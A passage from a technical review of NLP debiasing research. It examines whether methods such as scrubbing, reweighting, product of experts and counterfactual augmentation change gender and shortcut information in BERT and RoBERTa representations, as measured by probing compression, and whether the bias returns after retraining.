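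The results also depend on how output bias is measured. When Orgad and colleagues took the share of women in each occupation from US labour statistics instead of the training data, the relationship between the TPR correlation and compression disappeared. The text used for probing also affects the results, and Orgad and Belinkov later compared compression scores from two datasets.

### The baseline for a fall or a rise

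Statements that encoded bias "fell" or "rose" depend on the model used for comparison. In the occupation task, the compression scores run in this order:

| Encoder | Compression |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, before fine-tuning | 10.12 |
| Fine-tuned on oversampled data | 8.52 |
| Random weights, no training | 5.61 |
| Fine-tuned on original data | 4.12 |
| Fine-tuned on subsampled data | 3.57 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed data | 1.70 |

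Oversampling doubled compression relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but compression was still lower than in the pretrained encoder. Comparing the debiased models with the pretrained encoder would therefore suggest that all four training sets reduced encoded gender. The effect of debiasing itself should be measured against ordinary fine-tuning, which accounts for a large drop on its own.

A probe can extract gender more easily from an encoder with random weights than from the ordinary fine-tuned model, even though the untrained encoder cannot have learned any stereotypes. This is probably because the biographies contain words such as "she" and "his". Random layers scramble the numbers for these words without erasing the differences between them, so a probe can still detect those differences. In this task, compression therefore partly measures how well an encoder preserves information stated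 explicitly in the text.

The coreference scores show the opposite pattern. An encoder with random weights and the pretrained encoder both scored below 1, so neither helped the probe predict stereotypical gender for new professions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 1.98. Because the researchers masked the pronouns, the probe had to rely on what the encoder associated with the profession word. That association is much closer to the stereotype that WinoBias tests in the outputs, which may be one reason compression tracked output bias so much better for coreference.

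Surface words also complicate the result for scrubbing. A probe identified gender with 90.7 percent accuracy on the unscrubbed data and 68.8 percent after scrubbing. To find the remaining clues, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on the scrubbed biographies, deleted the most informative words and repeated the process. Words such as "children" and "families" were associated with women, and "software" and "sports" with men. Even among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men.

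The 68.8 percent is close to the 68 percent that earlier researchers reached with a classifier that read scrubbed biographies directly. The paper does not specify whether the biographies used to test the scrubbed models kept their pronouns, although its overview diagram mentions probing on "the debiased and original dataset". If the test biographies were scrubbed too, the missing words, rather than a change in the encoder, would partly explain why compression was low and bias did not return.

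### Gender information across layers and after fine-tuning

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, examined the baseline more closely. They measured gender compression on the same kind of biographies at every layer of several encoders, including two sizes of BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. They did the same for copies with random weights. They define compression as the online code length divided by the uniform code length, the reverse of Voita and Titov's original ratio. But they interpret higher scores as more gender information and report values above 20, which only makes sense with the original ratio.

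In the pretrained encoders, compression fell through the early and middle layers and rose again towards the end. At the lowest point, gender was harder to extract than from the random copy. The final layer, which later users usually build on, had the highest compression, about 23 in both sizes of BERT.

The researchers then fine-tuned the encoders to predict occupations, without any debiasing. Compression fell substantially, especially in the final layers, and was often lower than in random encoders fine-tuned on the same task. This agrees with the drop from 10.12 to 4.12 in the earlier experiments. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning replaces information about gender with information about the task, and that much of the remaining bias may therefore come from the classification head.

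The fall in compression alone does not establish this. Before any debiasing, the fine-tuned RoBERTa in the study by Orgad and colleagues had lower compression than the random encoder but still had a TPR correlation of 0.76, so its representations contained enough gender information for a head to use. Scrubbing and subsampling also gave different results after retraining, which suggests that encoders differ in how much bias they make available to a new head.

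The same result shows a problem with Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's definition of bias, which counts a layer as biased if gender is clearly easier to extract from it than from a random encoder. By this definition, the final layer of the ordinary RoBERTa model would not count as biased, even though the model treats women and men unequally. A random encoder is a useful baseline for judging what pretraining has added, but matching it does not show that a layer's gender information is harmless.

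### Debiasing a language model before fine-tuning

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also studied encoders that were debiased before they were adapted to the occupation task. One method was counterfactual augmentation of ordinary text, and another was stronger dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during training and may discourage it from learning accidental associations. They compared applying these methods to the larger BERT from the start of pretraining with adding them afterwards.

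Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used three benchmarks to measure the effect on outputs. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, so the ideal score is 50. StereoSet combines a test of stereotypes with a test of language ability, and DiFair measures whether a model stays neutral when gender is irrelevant. The ideal score on both is 100. They call the benchmarks intrinsic, but this report counts all three as measures of outputs because they score the words a model predicts.

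| Version of BERT-large | Final-layer compression | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 55.3 | 64.0 | 58.7 |
| Augmentation during pretraining | 11.98 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 84.3 |
| Augmentation afterwards | 20.34 | 56.9 | 69.1 | 84.6 |

The two augmented versions scored very similarly on StereoSet and DiFair, though the version augmented later moved slightly further from the ideal on CrowS-Pairs. In their representations, augmentation during pretraining cut compression almost in half, while later augmentation cut it by only 12 percent. A plausible explanation is that a network that has already learned to encode gender can adjust its predictions without losing that information, whereas augmentation from the start affects what the network learns.

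When the researchers added extra dropout to the smaller BERT after pretraining, all three benchmarks improved slightly, but final-layer compression rose from 23.47 to 24.63. This increase is small, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs. In the experiments on RoBERTa, changing only the random seed often shifted compression by more than one point, so the result is better evidence that dropout failed to remove gender information than that it added any.

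No method met Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's target for reducing gender information, which was that every layer of a debiased model should score no higher than the original model and at most slightly above a random encoder. They conclude that debiasing during pretraining is more reliable. Their evidence comes mainly from augmentation in one size of BERT, since dropout during pretraining had a smaller effect.

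### Giving less weight to easy examples

Other training methods have reduced extractability more consistently. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned BERT alongside a second classifier, used to detect examples that might teach BERT a biased shortcut. In one version, this classifier predicted a person's gender from BERT's current representation of their biography. When the prediction was confident and correct, the biography counted for less in BERT's training.

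The weight of each example was

weight = (1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct gender and γ sets the strength of debiasing. With γ = 2, a biography whose gender the detector predicts with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01. One with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, so it counts 25 times as much. If γ is 0, every example has a weight of 1 and training is ordinary.

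The second version, BLIND, needs no gender labels. Its detector predicts whether BERT will classify a biography correctly, without information about the task. The idea is that if a simple classifier can predict that BERT will succeed, BERT may be relying on a simple cue. The detector reduced the weight of 95 percent of the biographies that BERT classified correctly and 33 percent of those it got wrong.

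Both versions reduced gender compression in BERT as γ increased, although some settings were noisy. The same happened with race on the Twitter task that Elazar and Goldberg used. BLIND had this effect even though no part of its training used information about gender or race.

The outputs improved on only some measures. On occupations, the gender detector reduced the TPR correlation from 0.81 to 0.60, and BLIND reduced it to 0.69. But BLIND left the typical size of the TPR gaps unchanged, and accuracy fell from 86.4 to 82.6 percent. A control detector trained on random labels had no significant effect on bias, so the improvement did not come simply from adding a second classifier.

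### When outputs and representations move separately

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, found much less connection between the two kinds of bias. They froze BERT, trained a smaller network on its representations to predict occupations, and compared methods that target the outputs with methods that target the smaller network's representations. Their fairness score is 100 minus a typical TPR gap in percentage points, with larger gaps given more weight. They measured encoded gender by the accuracy of a nonlinear probe.

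| Method | Target | Fairness of outputs | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| FairBatch | Outputs | 89.5 | 98.0% |
| EOGLB | Outputs | 88.4 | 97.2% |
| Gate | Outputs, using gender as an input | 90.4 | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training | Representations | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive training | Representations | 84.3 | 76.3% |

FairBatch changes how often examples from each group appear during training, and EOGLB changes how much weight they receive. Both made the outputs fairer but left gender almost perfectly readable from the model's internal representations, much as subsampling did in the RoBERTa experiments. Gate gives the model each person's gender explicitly and trains it on balanced data. Its outputs were among the fairest, and it predicted occupations most accurately.

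The contrastive method had the opposite effect, making gender considerably harder to extract without making the outputs fairer. It moves representations of people with the same occupation closer together while mixing those of women and men. On a similar Twitter task, the method reduced probe accuracy for race from 87.9 to 54.2 percent and also raised fairness from 61.2 to 88.1. Shen and colleagues found that its fairness results became less competitive as they increased the number of occupations, which may explain why it did poorly with all 28.

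Across the methods, the correlation between the fairness of representations and the fairness of outputs was 0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies. These figures are limited evidence because Shen and colleagues calculated them from large simulated samples based on only five runs of each of eight methods.

This finding conflicts with advice from Orgad and colleagues, who say that lower compression provides confidence that one model is less biased than another. Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured output bias at different points. In the RoBERTa experiments on occupations, compression became informative mainly after researchers retrained the head on biased data. Shen and colleagues measured the outputs of the heads they had just trained, and did not test whether bias would return. Their results show that low extractability is a poor guide to a model's current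 fairness, but not whether it predicts how the model will behave with a new head.

### Lowering extractability on purpose

In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) tested how far gender extractability can fall when researchers try to reduce it, using biographies without explicit gender words. They trained nonlinear probes and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for women and men, so that guessing gives 50 percent.

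| Training | BERT: gender probe | BERT: occupation accuracy | RoBERTa: gender probe | RoBERTa: occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.3% | 84.6% | 66.2% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning with an adversary | 60.8% | 84.0% | 61.6% | 84.1% |
| Low-variance training | 59.2% | 84.0% | 55.6% | 83.8% |

The researchers' own method, low-variance training, adds a penalty for the distance between each biography's representation and the average representation for that occupation. This makes the representations of nurses' biographies more alike, whoever they describe. The method uses no gender labels, and it trains small added modules called adapters instead of the whole encoder. It lowered probe accuracy more than the adversary did and reduced occupation accuracy by less than one percentage point.

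This may also help explain why ordinary fine-tuning makes gender harder to extract. Training a model only to recognise occupations does little to preserve differences between two nurses, including gender. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore push their representations together as a side effect, whereas the added penalty is designed to do so. Even then, gender could still be predicted better than chance, partly because it is correlated with occupation.

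Masoudian and colleagues also started from a version of BERT that other researchers had already debiased. After they trained adapters on the biographies, a probe predicted gender from this version with 64.5 percent accuracy, compared with 67.0 percent for ordinary BERT. On a second dataset, made up of tweets, the probe was more accurate with the debiased version (73.7 percent) than with ordinary BERT (70.7 percent).

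## Controlled experiments on dataset shortcuts

In the gender experiments, extractability fell with some debiasing methods and rose with others, such as oversampling. Mendelson and Belinkov had already found a more consistent rise for dataset shortcuts, a different kind of bias, in language inference and fact-checking. Most of the debiasing methods they tried made the shortcut easier to extract from the model's representations.

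### Word overlap and negation

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the question open (neutral). Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, give two pairs that look alike:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
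|---|---|---|
| A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill. | A little kid in blue sledding. | Yes |
| The young lady is giving the old man a hug. | The young man is giving the old man a hug. | No |

In both pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In most such pairs in the usual training data, the premise entails the hypothesis, so a model can do well by checking for shared words instead of comparing meanings. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one inference dataset and tested it on full-overlap pairs from another. It correctly classified 99.7 percent of the pairs with entailment but only 13.3 percent of those without it.

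Negation is another shortcut. Words such as "no" and "never" are common in contradicted hypotheses, so a model can often guess the answer without reading the premise. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) gives the example "There is no teacher in the room", a hypothesis paired with a premise about children working with a teacher's help.

### Training against a weak model

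The debiasing methods in these experiments use a weak model that learns the shortcut. Its predictions are used to reduce the main model's reliance on examples that the shortcut can solve, without changing the training texts. Some versions train both models at the same time. Researchers discard the weak model after training.

Researchers can make a model weak by giving it only shortcut features, such as the share of overlapping words, or by using a very small network, such as a TinyBERT with 4.4 million weights instead of BERT's 110 million. They can also train a full-sized model on only a few thousand examples. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) explains that a model trained this way already does well on examples that fit the shortcut but poorly on the rest.

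The methods differ in how they use the weak model's predictions. Let p_b and p_m be the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label. Debiased focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight:

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

combined prediction = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

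Training then applies the ordinary loss to the combined prediction. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the main model learns almost nothing from that example.

Suppose 1,000 training pairs have full overlap, of which 900 are entailed and 100 are not. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there are only two labels and the weak model gives "entailed" a probability of 0.9 for each of these pairs.

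| | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 900 | 100 |
| p_b | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total weight, ordinary training | 900 | 100 |
| Total weight, γ = 1 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| Total weight, γ = 2 | 900 × 0.01 = 9 | 100 × 0.81 = 81 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for answering "entailed" whenever it detects full overlap. With γ = 1, the two groups balance, so overlap alone no longer helps. With γ = 2, the weighting overcorrects, and full overlap becomes a cue for "not entailed". Product of experts also balances the groups in this example. If the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.9 for the entailed pairs and 0.1 for the others. Each pair affects the main model's update in proportion to one minus that probability, so the two groups' total effects cancel out.

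*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) points out that giving less weight to easy examples reduces the effective amount of training data, and reports some loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

Confidence regularization aims to avoid that loss. Researchers first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and the main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Where the weak model is confident and correct, the method makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme by raising each one to the power 1 − p_b and rescaling:

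target for a label = (teacher's probability)^(1 − p_b) / sum of the same quantity over all labels

If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the target is about 0.57 for an entailed pair in the example and 0.93 for one of the others. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports that this method preserves accuracy on ordinary inference data.

### Better outputs and more readable shortcuts

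Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on two inference datasets, SNLI (about 570,000 pairs) and MultiNLI (430,000), and on FEVER, which contains 180,000 claims to check against evidence. They combined the three objectives with different weak models and trained each combination with five random seeds. They then froze each model and trained linear probes to detect three properties:

- **Overlap:** every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.
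- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis appears as a sequence within the premise. For example, "The banker near the judge laughed" contains "the judge laughed" but does not entail it.
- **Negation:** the hypothesis or claim contains one of 27 negative words.

Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property. To measure the models' outputs on overlap, the researchers used HANS, a test set in which the premise always contains all the words of the hypothesis. The table shows the results for MultiNLI. Its accuracy figures cover only the hard HANS cases, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

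| Model (weak model in brackets) | Overlap: compression | Overlap: hard cases | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Focal loss (shortcut features) | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Product of experts (shortcut features) | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
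| Confidence regularization (few examples) | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss (few examples) | 4.1 | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Focal loss (TinyBERT) | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss (TinyBERT, trained together) | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |
| Product of experts (TinyBERT) | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Product of experts (TinyBERT, trained together) | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |

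All eight debiased models did better on the hard cases, and the shortcuts were easier to extract from them. For overlap, the number of bits needed to send one label fell from about 0.31 with the ordinary model to 0.20 with the model that had the highest compression. Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of debiasing within one method. As they raised γ from 1 to 4, compression increased for both overlap and subsequence. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods, because only γ changed.

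The paper also concludes that the methods that improve the outputs most tend to make the shortcut most extractable, but the evidence for this is weaker. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation between the improvement in outputs and the change in extractability for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six correlations were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. But each covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

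On SNLI, two debiasing methods were exceptions for overlap. The ordinary model's compression was 4.6, and most debiased models scored between 4.9 and 5.8. Confidence regularization lowered compression to 4.2, and focal loss with a separately trained TinyBERT lowered it to 4.1, although both improved accuracy on the hard cases. The same version of focal loss had produced one of the largest increases on MultiNLI.

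Accuracy on hard cases also exaggerates how much the outputs improve, because a model can raise it by answering "not entailed" more often. When Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT with product of experts, accuracy on the hard HANS cases rose from 29.3 to 62.2 percent, but accuracy on the entailed cases fell from 98.5 to 71.6 percent. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.9 to 66.9 percent.

### Negation

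Compression for negation rose in every debiased model, but the outputs did not always improve. The test sets contain harder examples that a model should not be able to solve from the hypothesis or claim alone.

| Dataset | Compression, ordinary | Compression, debiased | Hard accuracy, ordinary | Hard accuracy, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3.48 | 4.41 to 5.24 | 80.5% | 80.1 to 82.9% |
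| MultiNLI | 2.42 | 2.60 to 2.85 | 76.7% | 75.6 to 77.8% |
| FEVER | 2.97 | 3.00 to 3.31 | 56.0% | 56.2 to 62.2% |

The negative correlation comes from MultiNLI. Confidence regularization gave the highest compression there, 2.85, while its accuracy on the hard examples stayed at 76.6 percent. On FEVER, several of the increases are smaller than the ordinary model's standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds.

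### A replication and a method with the opposite effect

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the comparison with a single TinyBERT as the weak model for every method. They also tested a contrastive method of their own. These are their results for MultiNLI:

| Training | Overlap compression | Negation compression | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
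|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 2.44 | 84.16% | 61.22% |
| Reweighting by 1 − p_b | 3.68 | 2.53 | 82.56% | 66.18% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 2.47 | 81.62% | 67.27% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 2.70 | 84.15% | 64.89% |
| Contrastive method | 2.79 | 1.88 | 84.19% | 68.30% |

The three existing methods raised average compression for every shortcut on all three datasets, though some increases were small. This time, confidence regularization also raised overlap compression on SNLI, from 4.39 to 5.20, so the earlier exception may have depended on the choice of weak model.

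The contrastive method lowered compression in every comparison and achieved the best HANS accuracy. It moves the representations of two pairs closer together if the pairs have the same label but different shortcut features, and further apart if they have similar shortcut features but different labels. This directly trains the encoder to organise pairs by label instead of by overlap.

The earlier *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) trained encoders against several adversaries at once. Here too, the more bias the training removed from the representations, the better the models did on other inference datasets. Particular training methods therefore make shortcuts easier to read from the representations, and models can become more robust without this effect.

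### Why extractability can rise

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that weak-model methods make predictions less biased without making the encoder learn unbiased features. They add that the extra information these models encode may be useful. For example, a model that handles negation well may encode what the word "no" applies to. A probe that only detects negative words cannot distinguish this from a crude shortcut.

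They also checked whether debiasing makes information easier to extract in general. They probed the MultiNLI models for nine linguistic properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is singular. Average compression was higher in the debiased models than in the ordinary model for all nine, but most of the increases were within the variation between seeds. For tense, compression rose from 2.38 to 2.52. Overlap compression rose from 3.2 to an average of 4.3, so a general increase could explain only a small part of that rise.

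A model may also need to represent a shortcut in order to discount it. The answer often depends on word order when two sentences share all their words, and more on synonyms when they share few. A model that handles these cases differently needs some information about overlap. Negation also affects the correct answer directly, since removing "no" from "There is no teacher in the room" reverses its meaning.

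*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared overlap and negation with an artificial feature that was irrelevant to the right answer. After training designed to make models robust, the representations generally depended less on the artificial feature than on the other two. Removing information about overlap or negation from the representations also lowered accuracy on the task.

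Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found a similar loss in *UNMASK*, where deleting the directions associated with several shortcuts from BERT's representations lowered MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 percentage points. By contrast, a version of product of experts raised HANS accuracy by 12.6 points and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The deleted directions may have contained other useful information, so removing the shortcuts may not explain the whole loss.

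These results suggest that models need some information about overlap and negation. They do not show that a robust model needs more of this information than an ordinary one, and Lyu and colleagues' contrastive method is evidence that it doesn't. That method still left overlap compression at 2.79, well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured before fine-tuning.

The worked example suggests another explanation, which none of these studies tested directly. If debiasing overcorrects, the shortcut becomes useful again as a cue for the opposite answer, so training favors keeping it in the encoder's representations. This would fit the rise in compression with γ and the drop in accuracy on entailed HANS cases. But the model with the highest overlap compression used γ = 1, which balances the groups in the example. Overcorrection could still occur at that setting if the weak model were overconfident.

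Changes in the classification head could also explain some of the improvement in outputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that most of the benefit of one robust training method came from better weighting of features in the last layer. This helps explain why a shortcut can remain in the encoder, but not why it becomes easier to extract.

### Differences from the gender experiments

Mendelson and Belinkov warned that a similar rise would be alarming if it occurred with social bias. Several differences in design could explain why the later gender experiments gave mixed results.

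Most of the gender experiments changed the training data. Scrubbing, for example, leaves the encoder fewer gendered words to learn from. Weak-model methods keep every sentence, including its overlapping and negative words, and change only the loss.

The properties also differ in how useful they are for the task. Gender is not needed to recognise a nurse from a biography, and ordinary fine-tuning on biographies made gender harder to extract. Shared words are relevant when comparing two sentences, and ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI raised overlap compression from 1.9 to 3.2, with debiasing increasing it further.

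The loss alone cannot explain why gender compression generally fell as γ increased in the BLIND experiments, whereas overlap compression rose in the shortcut experiments. The BLIND experiments also trained BERT and used the same form of weight as debiased focal loss. The comparison is imperfect because BLIND's detector took the main model's own representations as input, while the weak models in the shortcut experiments were separate networks or used shortcut features.

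Recent results from image models also show no consistent rise. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, using data with few blond men. After ordinary training, a probe identified gender with 93.2 percent accuracy. After training with two debiasing methods that give more weight to examples on which another model performs poorly, the probe's accuracy was 90.6 and 93.4 percent. Accuracy was already high after ordinary training, so it had little room to rise, and measuring compression might have revealed a difference that accuracy missed.

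## Experiments that debias a model and then retrain it for another task

Researchers also test for lasting change without a probe. They debias a model, train it on a new task without further debiasing, and measure bias in its outputs on that task. This resembles ordinary practice, because many developers start from an encoder that someone else trained.

### What retraining can reveal

A typical experiment has four steps:

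1. Fine-tune an encoder and a head on a first task, using a debiasing method.
2. Discard the head and keep the encoder.
3. Add a new head with random weights, and train it together with the encoder on a second task in the ordinary way.
4. Measure bias in the outputs on the second task.

A good control is a model that goes through both rounds of training without debiasing. It is better than a model fine-tuned directly on the second task, which has had less training, because an extra round of training can change bias even without debiasing. If the debiased model ends up less biased than this control by more than chance variation, the difference must come from the encoder, because nothing else carries over from the first round.

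Even then, the encoder may contain as much information about gender as before, in a form that the second round of training is slower to use. If the improvement disappears, the debiasing may have been superficial, or it may have changed the encoder and the second round then reversed the change.

The recruiting model shows how this reversal can happen. As before, c is the encoder's weight on gender, w is the head's, and the old, biased decisions correspond to c × w = 0.5. Suppose debiasing changed only the old head, so c is still 1, and a new head starts with w = 0.1. Retraining on the biased decisions soon raises c × w from 0.1 back to 0.5.

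If debiasing removed gender from the encoder, c starts at 0, and freezing the encoder would keep it there. If the encoder is trained too, c can grow, because the small weight in the head gives it a gradient and the applications still contain information about each person's gender. With very small steps, training ends with c at about 0.70 and w at about 0.71, which fully restores the original bias. Regaining half of the bias takes about twelve times as much training as in the first case, so most of the improvement could survive a second round unless that round is long enough to erase it.

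### Bias reduction that partly survives fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested this design on RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They studied three biases, with two datasets for each:

- **Group names:** hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". The data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.
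- **Dialect:** toxicity detectors wrongly flag text in African American English more often than other text. The two datasets are known as FDCL and DWMW.
- **Gender:** the tasks were occupation prediction from biographies and coreference resolution on OntoNotes.

They used two debiasing methods in the first round. One was training against an adversary for dialect or gender. The other, explanation regularization, penalises the model for relying on particular words:

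loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of φ(w)²

Here φ(w) is the change in the model's prediction when the researchers delete the word w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For hate speech, the words were 25 group names.

The table shows the results when the first and second rounds used different datasets. The last column shows results for models debiased directly on the second task.

| Second task (first task in brackets) and measure | Second task only | Both tasks, no debiasing | Both tasks, debiased on the first | Debiased on the second task |
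|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab (Stormfront): false positive gap, lower is better | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront (Gab): false positive gap, lower is better | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Gab (Stormfront): accuracy on harmless news sentences | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
| Stormfront (Gab): accuracy on harmless news sentences | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| DWMW (FDCL): accuracy on tweets in African American English | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
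| OntoNotes (biographies): F1 gap on WinoBias, lower is better | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

The researchers calculated the false positive gap on sentences built from templates, by adding up how far the false positive rate for each group's sentences differs from the overall rate. The news sentences all mention a group, and the researchers treated all the tweets as harmless.

In hate speech and toxicity detection, the models debiased in the first round were less biased than both controls on all five measures. They did about as well as the controls on the second task, or slightly better. But more than two-thirds of the fall in the false positive gap occurred even without debiasing. On Gab, debiasing accounted for only 1.8 points of the 7.8-point fall, less than the standard deviation of 3.3 across runs. The dialect result is clearer because the 2.2-point gain from debiasing was larger than the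 variation between runs.

The strongest evidence comes from an easier test, in which Jin and colleagues split one dataset in half and trained the model on one half, then the other. On Gab, the false positive gap was 21.5 after ordinary training on the second half alone, 17.7 after ordinary training on both halves in turn, and 10.0 when training on the first half included debiasing. Debiasing accounted for most of the drop from 21.5 to 10.0.

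The same test gave weaker results for occupation prediction and on FDCL. For occupation prediction, the average TPR gap was 13.8 percentage points with ordinary training, 12.6 after two ordinary rounds and 12.0 after a debiased first round. Debiasing directly on the second half reduced it to 9.6. On FDCL, neither method made the final model less biased than ordinary training on the second half alone.

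In coreference resolution, training on biographies before OntoNotes gave the final model a larger WinoBias gap than training on OntoNotes directly. Debiasing during the biography training removed only part of the increase.

Reducing several biases in one encoder was also unreliable. Jin and colleagues debiased a model on Stormfront and FDCL together, then trained it on Gab. With an adversary for dialect, the false positive gap was 21.3, compared with 12.4 for the two-round control. Another combination covered all three biases and produced a WinoBias gap of only 4.9, but only one of its six runs succeeded. The other five produced models that could barely do the task.

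### Why some of the improvement lasted

To investigate why debiasing carried over, Jin and colleagues tracked how much the models relied on group names during retraining. In models debiased with explanation regularization, this reliance started low and stayed low. Its gradient was also smaller, so small changes to the encoder's weights affected it less. This fits the idea that debiasing can make a bias slower to relearn.

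Jin and colleagues also froze the debiased encoder and trained only the new head. If debiasing had removed the harmful information, freezing should have preserved the benefit. It did when the second task was Gab, where the false positive gap was 7.8 with a frozen encoder and 12.2 with full fine-tuning. But freezing increased bias in the other two tests. On the dialect tweets, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 64.8 percent. They suggest that a frozen encoder provides fewer useful features, so the new head relies on simple, misleading ones. Accuracy on DWMW also fell, from 91.2 to 83.3 percent, so the frozen models were worse overall.

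The researchers did not probe the representations. Their results show that debiasing can leave a useful change in the encoder, but not that the encoder contains less information about a group.

This is compatible with the superficial debiasing that Orgad and colleagues found after subsampling, where most of the correction was in the head and disappeared when the head was removed. Both methods that Jin and colleagues used target the encoder more directly than subsampling does. The adversary acts on the representations, and explanation regularization penalises reliance on specific words. Whether debiasing carries over to another task may therefore depend on the method, and a developer cannot tell from fair outputs on the first task whether it will.

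### Debiasing a general-purpose encoder first

Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction. They alter a pretrained model's representations, fine-tune the model on an ordinary task and check whether its outputs are fairer. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tested three such methods on BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a related encoder:

- **Context-debias** trains the model to make the representations of stereotyped words, such as "nurse", perpendicular to those of gendered words, such as "she".
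- **Sent-debias** finds the main gender directions and removes them from every representation.
- **Counterfactual augmentation** continues pretraining on text with added gender-swapped copies.

The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish words such as "king" and "queen", then tested it on stereotyped words in sentences without gendered words. The probe's confidence is the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

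The researchers then fine-tuned each model to classify biographies into 14 occupations, seven dominated by women and seven by men. The last column of the table shows how much swapping the gendered words in a biography changes the predicted probability, on average.

| BERT-large | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence | TPR gap | Change after gender swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
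| Context-debias | 62% | 0.16 | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 76% | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 75% | 0.16 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

None of the methods clearly changed the TPR gap, which varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between training runs. Context-debias is the most informative case because it made stereotypes much harder to extract without making the outputs fairer. One reason may be that it acts on a fixed list of words, while biographies contain many other clues to gender.

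Sent-debias made the probe much less confident but hardly less accurate, which suggests that the stereotypes were weaker but a classifier could still detect them. The method did make predictions much less sensitive to swapped gender words. Tokpo and colleagues note that in classification it removes gender from the representation of the whole text, which the classification head uses directly. This affects the outputs more than changing the representations of individual words does.

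They also tested the models on Jigsaw, a dataset for detecting toxic comments. Again, none of the three methods consistently reduced bias by itself. With the original BERT-large, the false positive rates for comments about women and men differed by 0.118. Adding gender-swapped copies of the comments to the task's training data reduced the difference to 0.065. Combining this with counterfactual augmentation during pretraining reduced it to 0.038. Tokpo and colleagues therefore recommend using such methods together with changes to the task's data.

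### How fine-tuning data can restore bias

A debiased model can relearn the bias from the data used to retrain it. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, applied three debiasing methods to seven pretrained encoders and then fine-tuned the encoders on three tasks. For two of the encoders, they measured output bias every 500 training steps, up to 5,500. Output bias rose during fine-tuning on all three tasks, in both the original and debiased versions.

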